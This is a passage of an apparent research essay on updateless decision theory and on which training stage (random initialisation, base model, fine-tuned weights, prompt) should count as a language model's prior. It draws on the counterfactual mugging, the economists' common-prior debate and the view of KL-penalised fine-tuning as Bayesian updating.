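# The prior of a trained AI model and the point from which it should act updatelessly

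## Choosing a policy by a prior, and why a trained model makes this hard

Decision theory asks how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. In the standard answer, each possible outcome has a probability, which is how likely the agent thinks it is, and a utility, which is how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of probability times utility over all the outcomes it might lead to, and the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Nearly everyone who accepts this also assumes that the probabilities are the agent's current ones, which reflect everything it has learned so far. An agent that uses its current probabilities is *updateful*. An *updateless* agent follows the course that looked best from some earlier state of belief, even after learning more.

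In a theoretical example, whoever describes the agent specifies its earlier state, but no such state is specified for a large language model, the kind of system behind today's AI assistants. Developers start from random numbers, train the model on an enormous body of text, train it again for the behaviour they want and then release it. This training changes what the model in effect believes, so anyone who wants it to act updatelessly, or worries that it might, has to say which of its past states counts as the earlier one.

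### The updateless rule

A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. "Hand over the money if someone asks for it, and otherwise carry on" is a small one. A *prior* is the probability distribution by which the agent compares policies, before it takes the evidence in question into account. With P for the prior, U for utility and w for a complete way the world might go, the expected utility of a policy π is

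$$EU_P(\pi)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid \pi)\,U(w)$$

The updateless rule is to choose

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,EU_P(\pi)$$

and then, on observing o, to do whatever π* prescribes for o. An updateful agent waits for the observation and picks a single action a:

$$a^{*}(o)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{w}P(w\mid a,o)\,U(w)$$

The last formula conditions on the observation o, and the first does not. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats this as one of two independent ways decision theories differ. The other is whether they count only what an act causes, as causal decision theory (CDT) does, or also what the act is evidence for, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does. Both have updateless versions. The formulas above are evidential, and a causal theorist would replace the conditioning on π or a with an intervention that sets it.

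According to the same paper, an agent that compares whole policies by its present beliefs will, in almost any sensible problem, do exactly what it would have done by comparing actions. To act updatelessly, it must also stop conditioning on what it has seen. Everything distinctive about an updateless agent's behaviour therefore depends on the distribution it uses in place of its present beliefs.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code and to a string holding all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm considers the programs that the universe might be, works out how each would run given each possible output, and returns the output whose consequences it most prefers. It never updates by setting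 the probability of worlds that its data contradict to zero and rescaling the rest, which is why the theory was later named updateless decision theory.

Dai's first version still chose an output separately for each input, and the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example where this fails. The agent sees how a coin landed and may take $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other face would have chosen differently. An agent that chooses separately for each input can settle on $10 because it expects its counterpart to do so. An agent that chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once gets $20 every time. Dai made this change in 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the revised version as a procedure in which the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping before any input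 arrives, remembers the best one, and then looks up its output when an input comes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this "policy selection" and credit it to Dai.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the standard test case and predates the theory by a few months. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid on tails. The person learns that the coin has landed tails and must decide whether to pay.

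Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = +$4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. The updateless agent goes by the first comparison and pays. The updateful agent goes by the second and keeps its money.

Now suppose the updateful agent hears about the game before the toss. It gives heads and tails even odds, so it thinks paying is the better policy. But it can also foresee that it will refuse on tails and that Omega will predict this, so it expects to make nothing. Nesov's remedy is to sign a contract with a third party that costs the agent $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega. On tails, the agent would then lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so it will pay. Omega can predict this, and the game is worth $4,950 again. An updateful agent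 would pay nearly $4,950 for this contract, which only stops it from later doing what it will then think best.

The timing of the commitment matters more for CDT than for EDT. In the wiki entry, Omega bases its prediction on a copy of the agent. A CDT agent will commit to paying before Omega makes the copy, because the commitment then causes the prediction. Between the copying and the reveal, it will refuse, even though it does not yet know how the coin landed. An EDT agent will commit at any time before the reveal, provided it regards its own choice as evidence about the copy's. This contrast assumes that neither agent thinks it might be the simulated copy. If it did, paying could make sense on updateful grounds too.

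The sums at stake can be large. In one problem from MacDermott and colleagues, an agent sees two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Updateful agents, whether causal or evidential, take both boxes and average $11,000. If they could bind themselves beforehand, they would commit to leaving the $1,000 when they see the million, and would average $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act gets the same average without having to bind itself. This is useful in Nesov's story, where Omega appears only after the coin toss and the agent has no chance to bind itself beforehand.

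The same structure can arise without a being like Omega. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a full dollar whenever she draws one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing costs 25 cents because Bob's probability stays at one half. To get the smaller average loss, she has to hide low cards even when she would rather show them.

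The obvious objection to paying Omega is that paying gains the agent nothing. Nesov strengthened this objection by stipulating that the coin is deterministic, so heads came up practically nowhere in reality, and that Omega will never return (repeated muggings raise a separate problem about learning). An updateful reasoner can agree that payers do better on average, but reply that this fact concerns what sort of agent to be and doesn't settle what to do now. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Abram Demski rejects this separation. Demski views an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, and argues that good advice should not set some of them against others. Demski does allow one defense of refusing, while admitting that it is unfinished. An agent that cares only about what happens in the actual world may treat how the coin landed as part of the question of what it values, and then its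 refusal need not conflict with anything it wanted earlier.

### Where the one half comes from

This arithmetic rests on the figure ½. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), the LessWrong contributor MBlume asked where that figure comes from. The problem can be restated with an urn that holds one marble, red or blue, in place of the coin. If the marble is red, Omega gives 1,000 units of utility to an agent that would have paid on blue. If it is blue, Omega asks the agent for the same amount. The agent has spent years investigating the marble, its estimate has drifted up and down, and other people have been running a prediction market on the colour. Paying is worth 1,000 × (P(red) − P(blue)), so it is worthwhile only if red is more likely than blue. Suppose the agent once put red at 60% and later at 40%, and Omega now reveals that the marble is blue. The agent should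 pay by the earlier estimate but not by the later one, and the problem doesn't specify which to use.

A prior must also assign odds to which beings the agent will meet. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a commenter proposed No-mega, a second being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. Whether paying is the better policy then depends on how likely the agent was to meet each being. With Nesov's sums, paying is better only if the probability of No-mega is below 99/299, or about one in three. Another commenter replied that once Omega has appeared, its existence is practically certain, so the agent can ignore No-mega. But this reply updates on Omega's arrival, just as the agent would update on learning how the coin landed. If the agent may take account of Omega's arrival but not the toss, its prior is fixed at some point between the two events, and someone has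 to justify choosing that point.

*Coherent Care* explains why the problem arises for updateless agents in particular. Demski separates two things that philosophers tend to conflate. A *decision-point* is a state of belief and preference together with a set of available actions. A *decision problem* is a function, possibly a random one, that takes in a whole decision procedure and produces a world. The function can consult the procedure as often as needed, and Omega's simulation is one such consultation. CDT and EDT need only the decision-point, because their recommendations depend on the agent's present beliefs, which the decision-point includes. An updateless procedure needs a prior, and the decision problem does not include one, so the agent has to supply it.

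Demski, who is sympathetic to the theory, considers this a real drawback and counts what the prior is in real life as one of the main philosophical questions for the theory's adherents. The essay's example is mathematical (which truths should the prior already include?) and doesn't involve training. Demski adds that the drawback is small where the notion of an agent already includes a prior. AIXI, an idealised agent that Demski and Garrabrant use for contrast, is defined with a prior over all computable environments that gives more weight to shorter programs. Dai's original design also includes a prior, because the programmers code in the possible worlds the agent cares about and how much each one counts.

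In a discussion under Dai's later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy argued that the prior is subjective. In her view, reasonable priors may fall into one broad class, but none of them is the right one, and each kind of agent does well in the kind of universe it expects under its prior. Dai had said there that a "subjective/arbitrary" choice would be unsatisfying. Even if Kosoy is right, an agent needs a particular prior before it can follow the rule, and it is unclear which prior a trained model has.

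### What a model learns, and when

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers begin by drawing the weights at random, so the network's first probabilities carry no information about the world. Some people think of this random draw as a sample from a prior, but that prior would be over the functions a network might compute, which is different from odds on how a coin landed.

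In *pretraining*, developers run the network over a vast collection of text. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The weights tend to accumulate whatever helps with prediction, including grammar, facts, the way people argue, and very likely some of the published arguments about Omega. The result is the *base model*. It continues text, but it is doubtful that it has preferences, which already makes it an odd fit for a theory that requires utilities as well as probabilities.

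*Fine-tuning* covers all the training that follows. Developers have the model imitate examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which outputs that earn a reward become more probable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe the leading language models of that time as reinforcement learners tied to a "purely predictive" base policy. In symbols, training of this sort maximises

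$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base, and β sets the price of moving. Fine-tuning can teach facts, but it also changes what the model does with the facts it has. An ideal reasoner who conditions on a new observation changes its odds and leaves its aims alone. Nothing guarantees that fine-tuning respects that division.

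At *deployment*, the developers usually freeze the weights and run many copies at once. Each copy then learns from its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and any documents or search results. That learning lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the system stores notes. Of all the stages, this one looks most like the textbook picture of fixed beliefs and incoming evidence.

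### Three coins

An example invented for this report illustrates why the choice matters. Someone tosses three fair coins, A, B and C, before a model's training begins, and all three land tails. Coin A's result appears in the pretraining text, the developers teach the model coin B's result during fine-tuning, and the model learns coin C's result only when a user mentions it in the prompt. Omega then asks for $100 three times, once for each coin, on Nesov's terms. The model cares about dollars and, by the time Omega asks, knows how every coin landed.

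An agent's *starting point* is the state of belief from which it is updateless. Paying is worth +$4,950 if the coin's result is unknown at the starting point, and −$100 if the coin is already known to be tails. The table gives the value of four policies from each possible starting point.

| Starting point | Pay for A, B and C | Pay for B and C | Pay for C only | Never pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | **+$14,850** | +$9,900 | +$4,950 | $0 |
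| Base model | +$9,800 | **+$9,900** | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Deployed weights | +$4,750 | +$4,850 | **+$4,950** | $0 |
| After the prompt (updateful) | −$300 | −$200 | −$100 | **$0** |

A model that is updateless from before pretraining pays all three times. One that is updateless from the base model's beliefs pays for B and C, one that is updateless from the deployed weights pays only for C, and an updateful model never pays. Each row's policy is best by that row's own probabilities, so which starting point gives the best results depends on whose probabilities we use to measure them. The updateful model does best by what actually happened, since it is the only one that loses no money, but judging by what actually happened means using the bottom row's probabilities.

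The example is much simpler than real cases. Real models rarely learn a fact with certainty, and at these stakes paying remains the better policy as long as the starting point gives heads a probability above 1 in 101. If the base model had read about coin A in one obscure document and was 98% sure of tails, an agent starting from its beliefs would still pay for A. The top row is the most artificial, because a randomly initialised network has no beliefs about coins. The even odds there have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the developers or from an imagined observer who knows only that the coins are fair.

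Omega's predictions also differ in difficulty from coin to coin. If coin C had landed heads, Omega would only need to run the finished model on a prompt reporting tails, but if coin A had landed heads, it would have to predict the behaviour of a model that nobody built, trained on different text. A policy can cover that case only if the training text counts as one of the agent's observations. This stretches the word "observation" considerably, and anyone who puts the starting point before pretraining has to accept it.

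Two copies of the finished model could have the same weights and prompt, agree about every coin and care equally about money, yet choose differently on coin B because one reasons from the base model and the other from the deployed weights. Learning more about the coin would not resolve their disagreement, which is about the prior. Economists have long debated whether reasonable agents can have different priors.

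## The economists' debate over the common prior

Most economic models of people with different information assume that everyone starts with the same prior. John Harsanyi introduced the practice in 1967 and 1968, in work on games whose players do not know one another's aims or beliefs. He treated such a game as if chance had first drawn the whole situation, including what each player would learn, from one distribution that every player accepts. The players' beliefs then differ only because they see different parts of the draw.

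Economists call this the *common prior assumption*. A common prior is a single distribution from which the beliefs of several agents all follow by conditioning on what each has learned. To write it down, let Ω be the set of possible states of the world. Each agent i divides Ω into cells, and knows which cell contains the true state but nothing finer. If Π_i(ω) is agent i's cell when the true state is ω, then p is a common prior if every agent's probability for every event A is

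$$P_i(A\mid\omega)=\frac{p(A\cap \Pi_i(\omega))}{p(\Pi_i(\omega))}$$

The agents may have different cells, but p is the same for all of them.

Harsanyi's reason for assuming a common prior, as Aumann (1976) reports it in *Agreeing to Disagree*, was that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, became the assumption's main defender. He took "information" very broadly, and in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) he counts experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. On this reading, all of a model's training would count as information, so two models with different training could still have a common prior at some point before either was trained.

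### Agreement and trade

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. *Common knowledge* is a strong condition, because it requires that both people know the two probabilities, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on without end.

The proof uses the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two agents. This event is a union of cells of agent 1's partition. Agent 1's probability for A is commonly known to be q₁, so it is q₁ in each of those cells. The prior probability of A given the event is a weighted average of the probabilities in those cells, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for agent 2 shows that this probability is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

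Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many times the other had tossed the coin, they couldn't tell how much evidence the other had, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. They would have to announce their revised probabilities and revise again, and Aumann's result implies that this continues until they agree.

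Two agents with a common prior can know each other's probability for an event A and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and A holds in states 1 and 4. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and agent 2 can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, agent 1 gives A probability 1/2, agent 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's probability was 1/3 or 1. The probabilities can differ because they are not common knowledge.

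Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied the idea to markets. Suppose that traders are risk-averse, that by their prior beliefs no further trade could benefit one of them without hurting another, and that they then receive private information. Their priors may differ, but they must agree on how likely each signal is given the facts that affect their payoffs. If it is then common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody expects to gain from it, and strictly risk-averse traders do not trade at all.

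Their worked example uses a single prior and a bet on an unknown quantity θ. Agent 2 pays agent 1 a dollar if θ equals 1, and agent 1 pays agent 2 a dollar if θ equals 2. A signal x is related to θ as follows.

| Signal x | Probability with θ = 1 | Probability with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Agent 1 learns only whether x is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and agent 2 learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. If x is 3, agent 1 assigns θ = 1 a probability of 0.20/0.30, or two thirds, and agent 2 assigns the same probability to θ = 2, so both like the bet.

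But agent 2 would refuse the bet at x = 1, where θ is probably 1. So if agent 1 sees {1, 2} and agent 2 accepts, x must be 2, where agent 1 will probably lose. Agent 1 should therefore refuse on {1, 2}, and on {5} as well. By the same reasoning, agent 2 should refuse on {1} and on {4, 5}. The bet can only go ahead at x = 3, where θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and a slightly risk-averse agent will refuse it there. The agents were willing to bet because of their private information, and each agent's acceptance reveals some of it.

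If no common prior fits two people's beliefs, both can still want to bet after learning that the other is willing. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) describes an asset worth either $1 or $2. Its owner assigns probability 2/3 to the lower value, and a possible buyer assigns it 1/3. Neither has any private information, and all of this is common knowledge. The asset's expected value is $1.33 for the owner and $1.67 for the buyer, so both want to trade at $1.50. Neither has a reason to reconsider on learning that the other is willing, because they already knew it.

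### Arguments for and against

In Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice, a person's preferences determine both their utilities and their probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists, who readily let utilities vary from person to person, were so unwilling to let probabilities vary.

According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, most of the reasons Morris found for assuming a common prior were practical. One is that a modeller who is free to choose each person's prior can explain any behaviour. Another is that apparent differences in priors are better modelled as mistakes in handling information, or as differences in utility. Hédoin finds neither convincing, since modellers already choose preferences freely, which is no less ad hoc than choosing priors freely. *Common Knowledge and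 Disparate Priors* also follows Morris in rejecting the claim that anything can happen without a common prior, since some outcomes remain impossible even when priors differ.

Harsanyi's own argument was about rationality. If two perfectly rational agents have the same information, nothing is left for them to disagree about. Hédoin grants that this has some force for lotteries and for natural events that recur often, though even there people may differ over whether the lottery is fair or whether the causes of the events are stable. It has much less force where the event depends on what other people believe. Suppose Ann has a set of criteria for choosing a rational prior and wants to predict Bob. Bob's behaviour depends on Bob's prior, so Ann's criteria give her the right probabilities only if Bob uses them too, and whether he does is one more thing she must form a belief about. The economist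 Herbert Gintis, whom Hédoin cites, accordingly treats common priors as a product of common culture. (Robin Hanson based a different argument on what agents believe about how their priors arose, summarised by Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*.)

Morris thought the most compelling argument against the assumption might be that it implies too much. If people had a common prior, they could never disagree publicly, even if they had started with different information, yet people who seem rational publicly disagree all the time. Aumann had noticed the problem in 1976 and called the evidence inconclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

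Another reply, in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, is that the usual statement of Aumann's theorem leaves out several of its premises. The proof requires that the agents share a prior and have common knowledge of which distribution it is. They must also have common knowledge that everyone updates by conditioning, and only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructs cases in which the agents share a prior, condition on truths and know what they know, but lack common knowledge of one of these facts. They then assign different probabilities to the same proposition, and those probabilities are common knowledge.

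A modified version of Aumann's four-state example shows how this can happen, though it is not one of Lederman's own cases. It adds a fifth state in which A fails, and the shared prior weights the five states 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, and A has probability 1/2 in both. Agent 2's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. In {1, 2, 3} agent 2 gives A probability 1/3. In {4, 5} the shared prior would yield 2/3, but in those two states agent 2 would have had a different prior, which also yields 1/3. Agent 1's probability for A is therefore 1/2 in every state and agent 2's is 1/3, so both probabilities are common knowledge. If the true state is 1, both agents are using the shared prior, but they still disagree because agent 2 thinks agent 1 may be unsure that they both are.

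The idea that the same evidence should lead to the same beliefs supports sharing a prior, but it is no reason to think that agents know which prior they share. Public disagreement is therefore weaker evidence against common priors than Morris suggested. But if agents may not know which prior they share, sharing one guarantees agreement only among agents who know a great deal about one another.

### Whether the earlier stage has to be real

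In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul asked whether there was ever a time when the agents held the prior, before they learned anything. He distinguished two ways to read the models, which Hédoin sets out in detail. On the "prior view", the agents once held the prior as their actual beliefs and then received their information. On the "hierarchy" view, they have only their present beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the other states of the model are a notation for describing these.

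Gul argued that neither reading supports Aumann. If the states are only notation, nobody ever held the prior, and an assumption about it is hard to interpret. If the earlier situation was real, the assumption is meaningful, but the agents need not have shared the same beliefs then or known each other's. They would also have needed probabilities for their own later choices, which Gul found problematic. In the abstract of *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul calls the second reading "distinctively non-Bayesian".

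In a reply the same year, Aumann argued that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. By Hédoin's account, he considers agents over time, on the conditions that agents with the same information have the same probabilities and that they update by Bayes' rule when they learn more. Aumann proved that such agents have a common prior. If their probabilities differed at a real earlier stage, they must already have had different information, and one can imagine a still earlier stage at which they agreed. Aumann saw nothing odd in relying on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed", because axiomatic arguments often do. Hédoin objects that the first condition restates the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only people who already accept that assumption. That seems right, although Aumann does show that the assumption can be stated without any claim about history.

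Aumann once tried to describe the hypothetical stage, in an argument that he included in a 1985 draft but left out of the published paper. Gilboa (1992) recounts it in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*. People differ in what they have experienced, so Aumann went back to birth. They still differ in their genes, so he went back further, to "empty shells" that can reason but don't yet know which people they will become. Nothing distinguishes one shell from another, he argued, so they must have the same prior.

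Aumann himself found the flaw, which is that two shells can contain exactly the same sentences and still disagree if one of the sentences is "I am more likely than the other shell to become player 1". To rule this out, one must also assume that shells which are alike from the inside agree about the world. Gilboa adds that if a shell has no preferences, Savage's method cannot derive probabilities from its choices, and its prior becomes "somewhat metaphysical". Anyone who applied the argument to AI models and placed the models' common prior before training would face the same difficulty, because an untrained network has no preferences either.

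### Common priors without an earlier stage

Gul complained that without an earlier stage we do not know what accepting a common prior means. Several theorists answered by describing common priors entirely in terms of present beliefs. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) uses an example of Gul's to show what such a description has to capture. Agent 1 knows whether it is raining. Agent 2 does not, and gives rain a probability of either 40% or 50%. Agent 1 thinks Agent 2 is equally likely to hold either probability. The last column of the table shows what a security pays, with Bonanno and Nehring's amounts multiplied by a hundred.

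| State | Weather | Agent 2's probability of rain | Security pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 40% | $0 |
| 2 | Rain | 50% | $22 |
| 3 | Dry | 40% | $20 |
| 4 | Dry | 50% | $2 |

A common prior would have to give states 1 and 2 equal weight, because agent 1 thinks them equally likely when it rains, and likewise states 3 and 4. But then agent 2's probability of rain would be the same in both of agent 2's cells. Since it differs between them, no common prior exists. Aumann's theorem does not reveal this because, apart from trivial cases, there is no event for which both agents' probabilities are common knowledge. The security does reveal it, because the agents' expectations of its payoff are common knowledge and differ. Agent 1 expects it to pay $11 whatever the weather, and agent 2 expects it to pay $12 whatever agent 2's own probability of rain, so both would gladly trade it at $11.50.

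This is an instance of a general result. Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg proved independently in the 1990s that when the number of states is finite, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that the agents could all agree to (recounted in Hellman and Pintér, 2024, *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*). In Bonanno and Nehring's version for two agents, a weak form of common prior holds at the actual state exactly when the agents never "agree to disagree" about any aspect of belief, including expected values. A stronger form also requires that neither agent holds a false belief and that the agents commonly believe this.

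*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) gives a different test. Suppose we ask one agent for the expected value of some quantity, ask the other what they expect that answer to be, and keep alternating. The answers always settle on one number. A common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, that number is the same whichever agent goes first. (With more agents, any order will do as long as everyone keeps getting a turn.) In the example, the answers for the probability of rain settle on 45% from either start, but those for the security stay at $11 if agent 1 goes first and $12 if agent 2 does.

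So to accept a common prior is to accept a claim about present beliefs, roughly that they rule out any bet everyone would knowingly take. This equivalence is less straightforward with infinitely many states. *The Common Prior Assumption in Belief Spaces* (Simon, 2000) gives a four-person example that has a common prior overall but none on any set of states that the four commonly know.

Lipman showed that very little of this claim can ever be checked. For any finite model in which the agents have different priors but agree about which states are possible, and any number N, there is another model with a common prior in which the agents have the same beliefs, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to N levels. In this second model, the agents' beliefs differ because they have different information.

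For N = 1 and the asset above, the construction has two copies of the low value and two of the high value, all four equally likely. The owner can't tell the two low copies and the first high copy apart, and so gives the low value probability 2/3. The buyer can't tell the first low copy and the two high copies apart, and so gives it probability 1/3. If the true state is the first low copy, these probabilities match the original ones. But the owner then thinks the true state might be the second low copy, where the buyer would be certain that the asset is worth $1. Adding more copies moves this discrepancy to higher levels of beliefs about beliefs but never removes it.

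This means that no finite list of two agents' beliefs about beliefs can show that they lack a common prior, unless one agent considers something possible that the other rules out.

### Two meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" has had two meanings in this debate. A *historical prior* is the set of beliefs an agent actually held before it learned something. An *as-if prior* is any distribution that yields the agent's present beliefs when conditioned on what the agent now knows, whether or not the agent ever held it. Gul's "prior view" concerns historical priors, while Morris, Feinberg, Samet, and Bonanno and Nehring characterise as-if priors.

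An agent can have many as-if priors. In an example from Hellman and Pintér, an agent can tell states {1, 2, 3} from {4, 5} and considers the states within each cell equally likely. It could have started from probability 1/5 for every state, or from 1/6 for each of the first three and 1/4 for each of the last two. Both priors give the same beliefs within each cell. In general, any weighted average of the beliefs the agent would have in its different cells is an as-if prior, and the weights are arbitrary. Hellman and Pintér conclude that "posteriors are prior to priors", because the agent's current beliefs govern its behaviour.

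That is true of an updateful agent, but not of an updateless one. In the counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, and let h be the probability of heads in a candidate prior. Conditioning on tails produces the same beliefs for every h below 1, namely that the coin certainly landed tails. So every such h is an as-if prior. The policy of paying Omega is worth

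$$10{,}000\,h-100\,(1-h)=10{,}100\,h-100$$

This is positive only if h is greater than 1/101. At h = 1/2 paying is the better policy, as before, but at h = 1/200 paying is worth −$49.50. The agent's present beliefs are consistent with both priors, but it should pay under one and refuse under the other. An updateless agent needs the prior probability of heads to choose its policy, and conditioning discards that probability.

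Hellman and Pintér have a test for whether a distribution counts as a prior, but it doesn't help here because every value of h passes. A distribution fails if it gives a negative expected value to some bet that the agent would accept in every one of its cells. An agent that will know how the coin landed accepts a bet in both cells only if the bet loses nothing on either heads or tails. No value of h gives such a bet a negative expected value.

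Even if the agent still believes the coin was fair, that belief fixes h at one half only if we add a rule that an agent's prior should match the known chances. The rule is plausible for an ordinary coin toss, but it doesn't help with MBlume's marble, whose colour was settled all along, or with Nesov's deterministic coin.

Other agents' beliefs could narrow the choice of prior. Samet proved that a common prior is unique within each smallest set of states that the agents commonly know, but the division of probability among those sets is free. If a bystander has not seen the coin and gives heads 50%, one half is the only value of h that the agent and bystander could share. If the bystander has also seen the coin, and this is common knowledge, heads and tails belong to separate sets and h is free. Even in the first case, the bystander's beliefs fix h only if the agent adopts the bystander's prior,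 which the agent's own beliefs do not require.

A definite answer therefore requires something beyond the agent's present beliefs, and the most obvious candidate is a historical prior. Gul doubted that the players in economic models ever had one. A trained model did at least pass through earlier states, and its developers may have kept copies of some of them. It is less clear whether any of those states was a state of belief in the required sense. The base model is the natural one to examine first.

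## Whether pretraining supplies the prior

The base model has the best claim to be a language model's prior of all the states the model passes through. Its developers fit it to writing by people of many periods and opinions, so it gives some probability to almost anything a person might write. They do this before they train in any goal, so its probabilities have not shifted towards whatever earns a later assistant its reward. The base model also actually existed, and anyone with its weights can run it and read off its probabilities.

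If the base model is the prior, fine-tuning should look like an update, in which the base model's probabilities, combined with some further evidence, give the finished model's. A theorem establishes roughly this for a common kind of reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning as an update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin with what happens when developers train a model for reward alone. The best it can do is to put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and in practice such models become repetitive and less fluent. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write π₀(x) for the base model's probability of a whole text x, π(x) for the tuned model's, and r(x) for the reward. Training then maximises

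$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

which is the objective given earlier, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence written out. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives log π₀(x) + r(x)/β = log π*(x) + log Z. Substituting this into J yields

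$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best that training can reach. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood (how strongly the evidence favours each possibility). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

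Suppose the base model gives answer A probability 0.8 and answer B probability 0.2. A earns a reward of 0, B earns 1, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities by e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.39 gives 0.8 and 1.48, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. At these probabilities J is about 0.41. Keeping the base probabilities would score 0.20, and always answering B would score slightly less than that, because the penalty cancels most of the reward.

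The penalty weight β determines how much the reward counts as evidence. The model almost always answers B at β = 0.1, but only 23% of the time at β = 5. Developers do not always use an explicit penalty, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that adding one often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

Multiplying by exp(r/β) can be reversed, unlike conditioning on tails, which discards the prior probability of heads. Someone who knows the rewards and β can divide them out and turn 0.35 and 0.65 back into 0.8 and 0.2. The tuned model's probabilities alone are not enough, since a base model at 0.5 and 0.5 with a reward of about 0.31 for B would have produced the same tuned probabilities.

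Korbak and colleagues describe training as an update over texts, where the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. This update can happen without anyone learning anything about the world. If raters like cheerful forecasts, for example, training will make the model predict sunshine more often, even though the weather hasn't changed. The theorem therefore makes the base model a prior over what to write, whereas the updateless rule needs a prior over ways the world might go. Korbak and colleagues don't discuss updateless agents or explain how to get from one prior to the other.

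### Selecting a character

In a second account of fine-tuning, the model learns something more like a fact, namely who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs, aims and habits. A base model can therefore simulate many characters, or personas, real and fictional. Developers then fine-tune it on dialogues between a user and "the Assistant". In their view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

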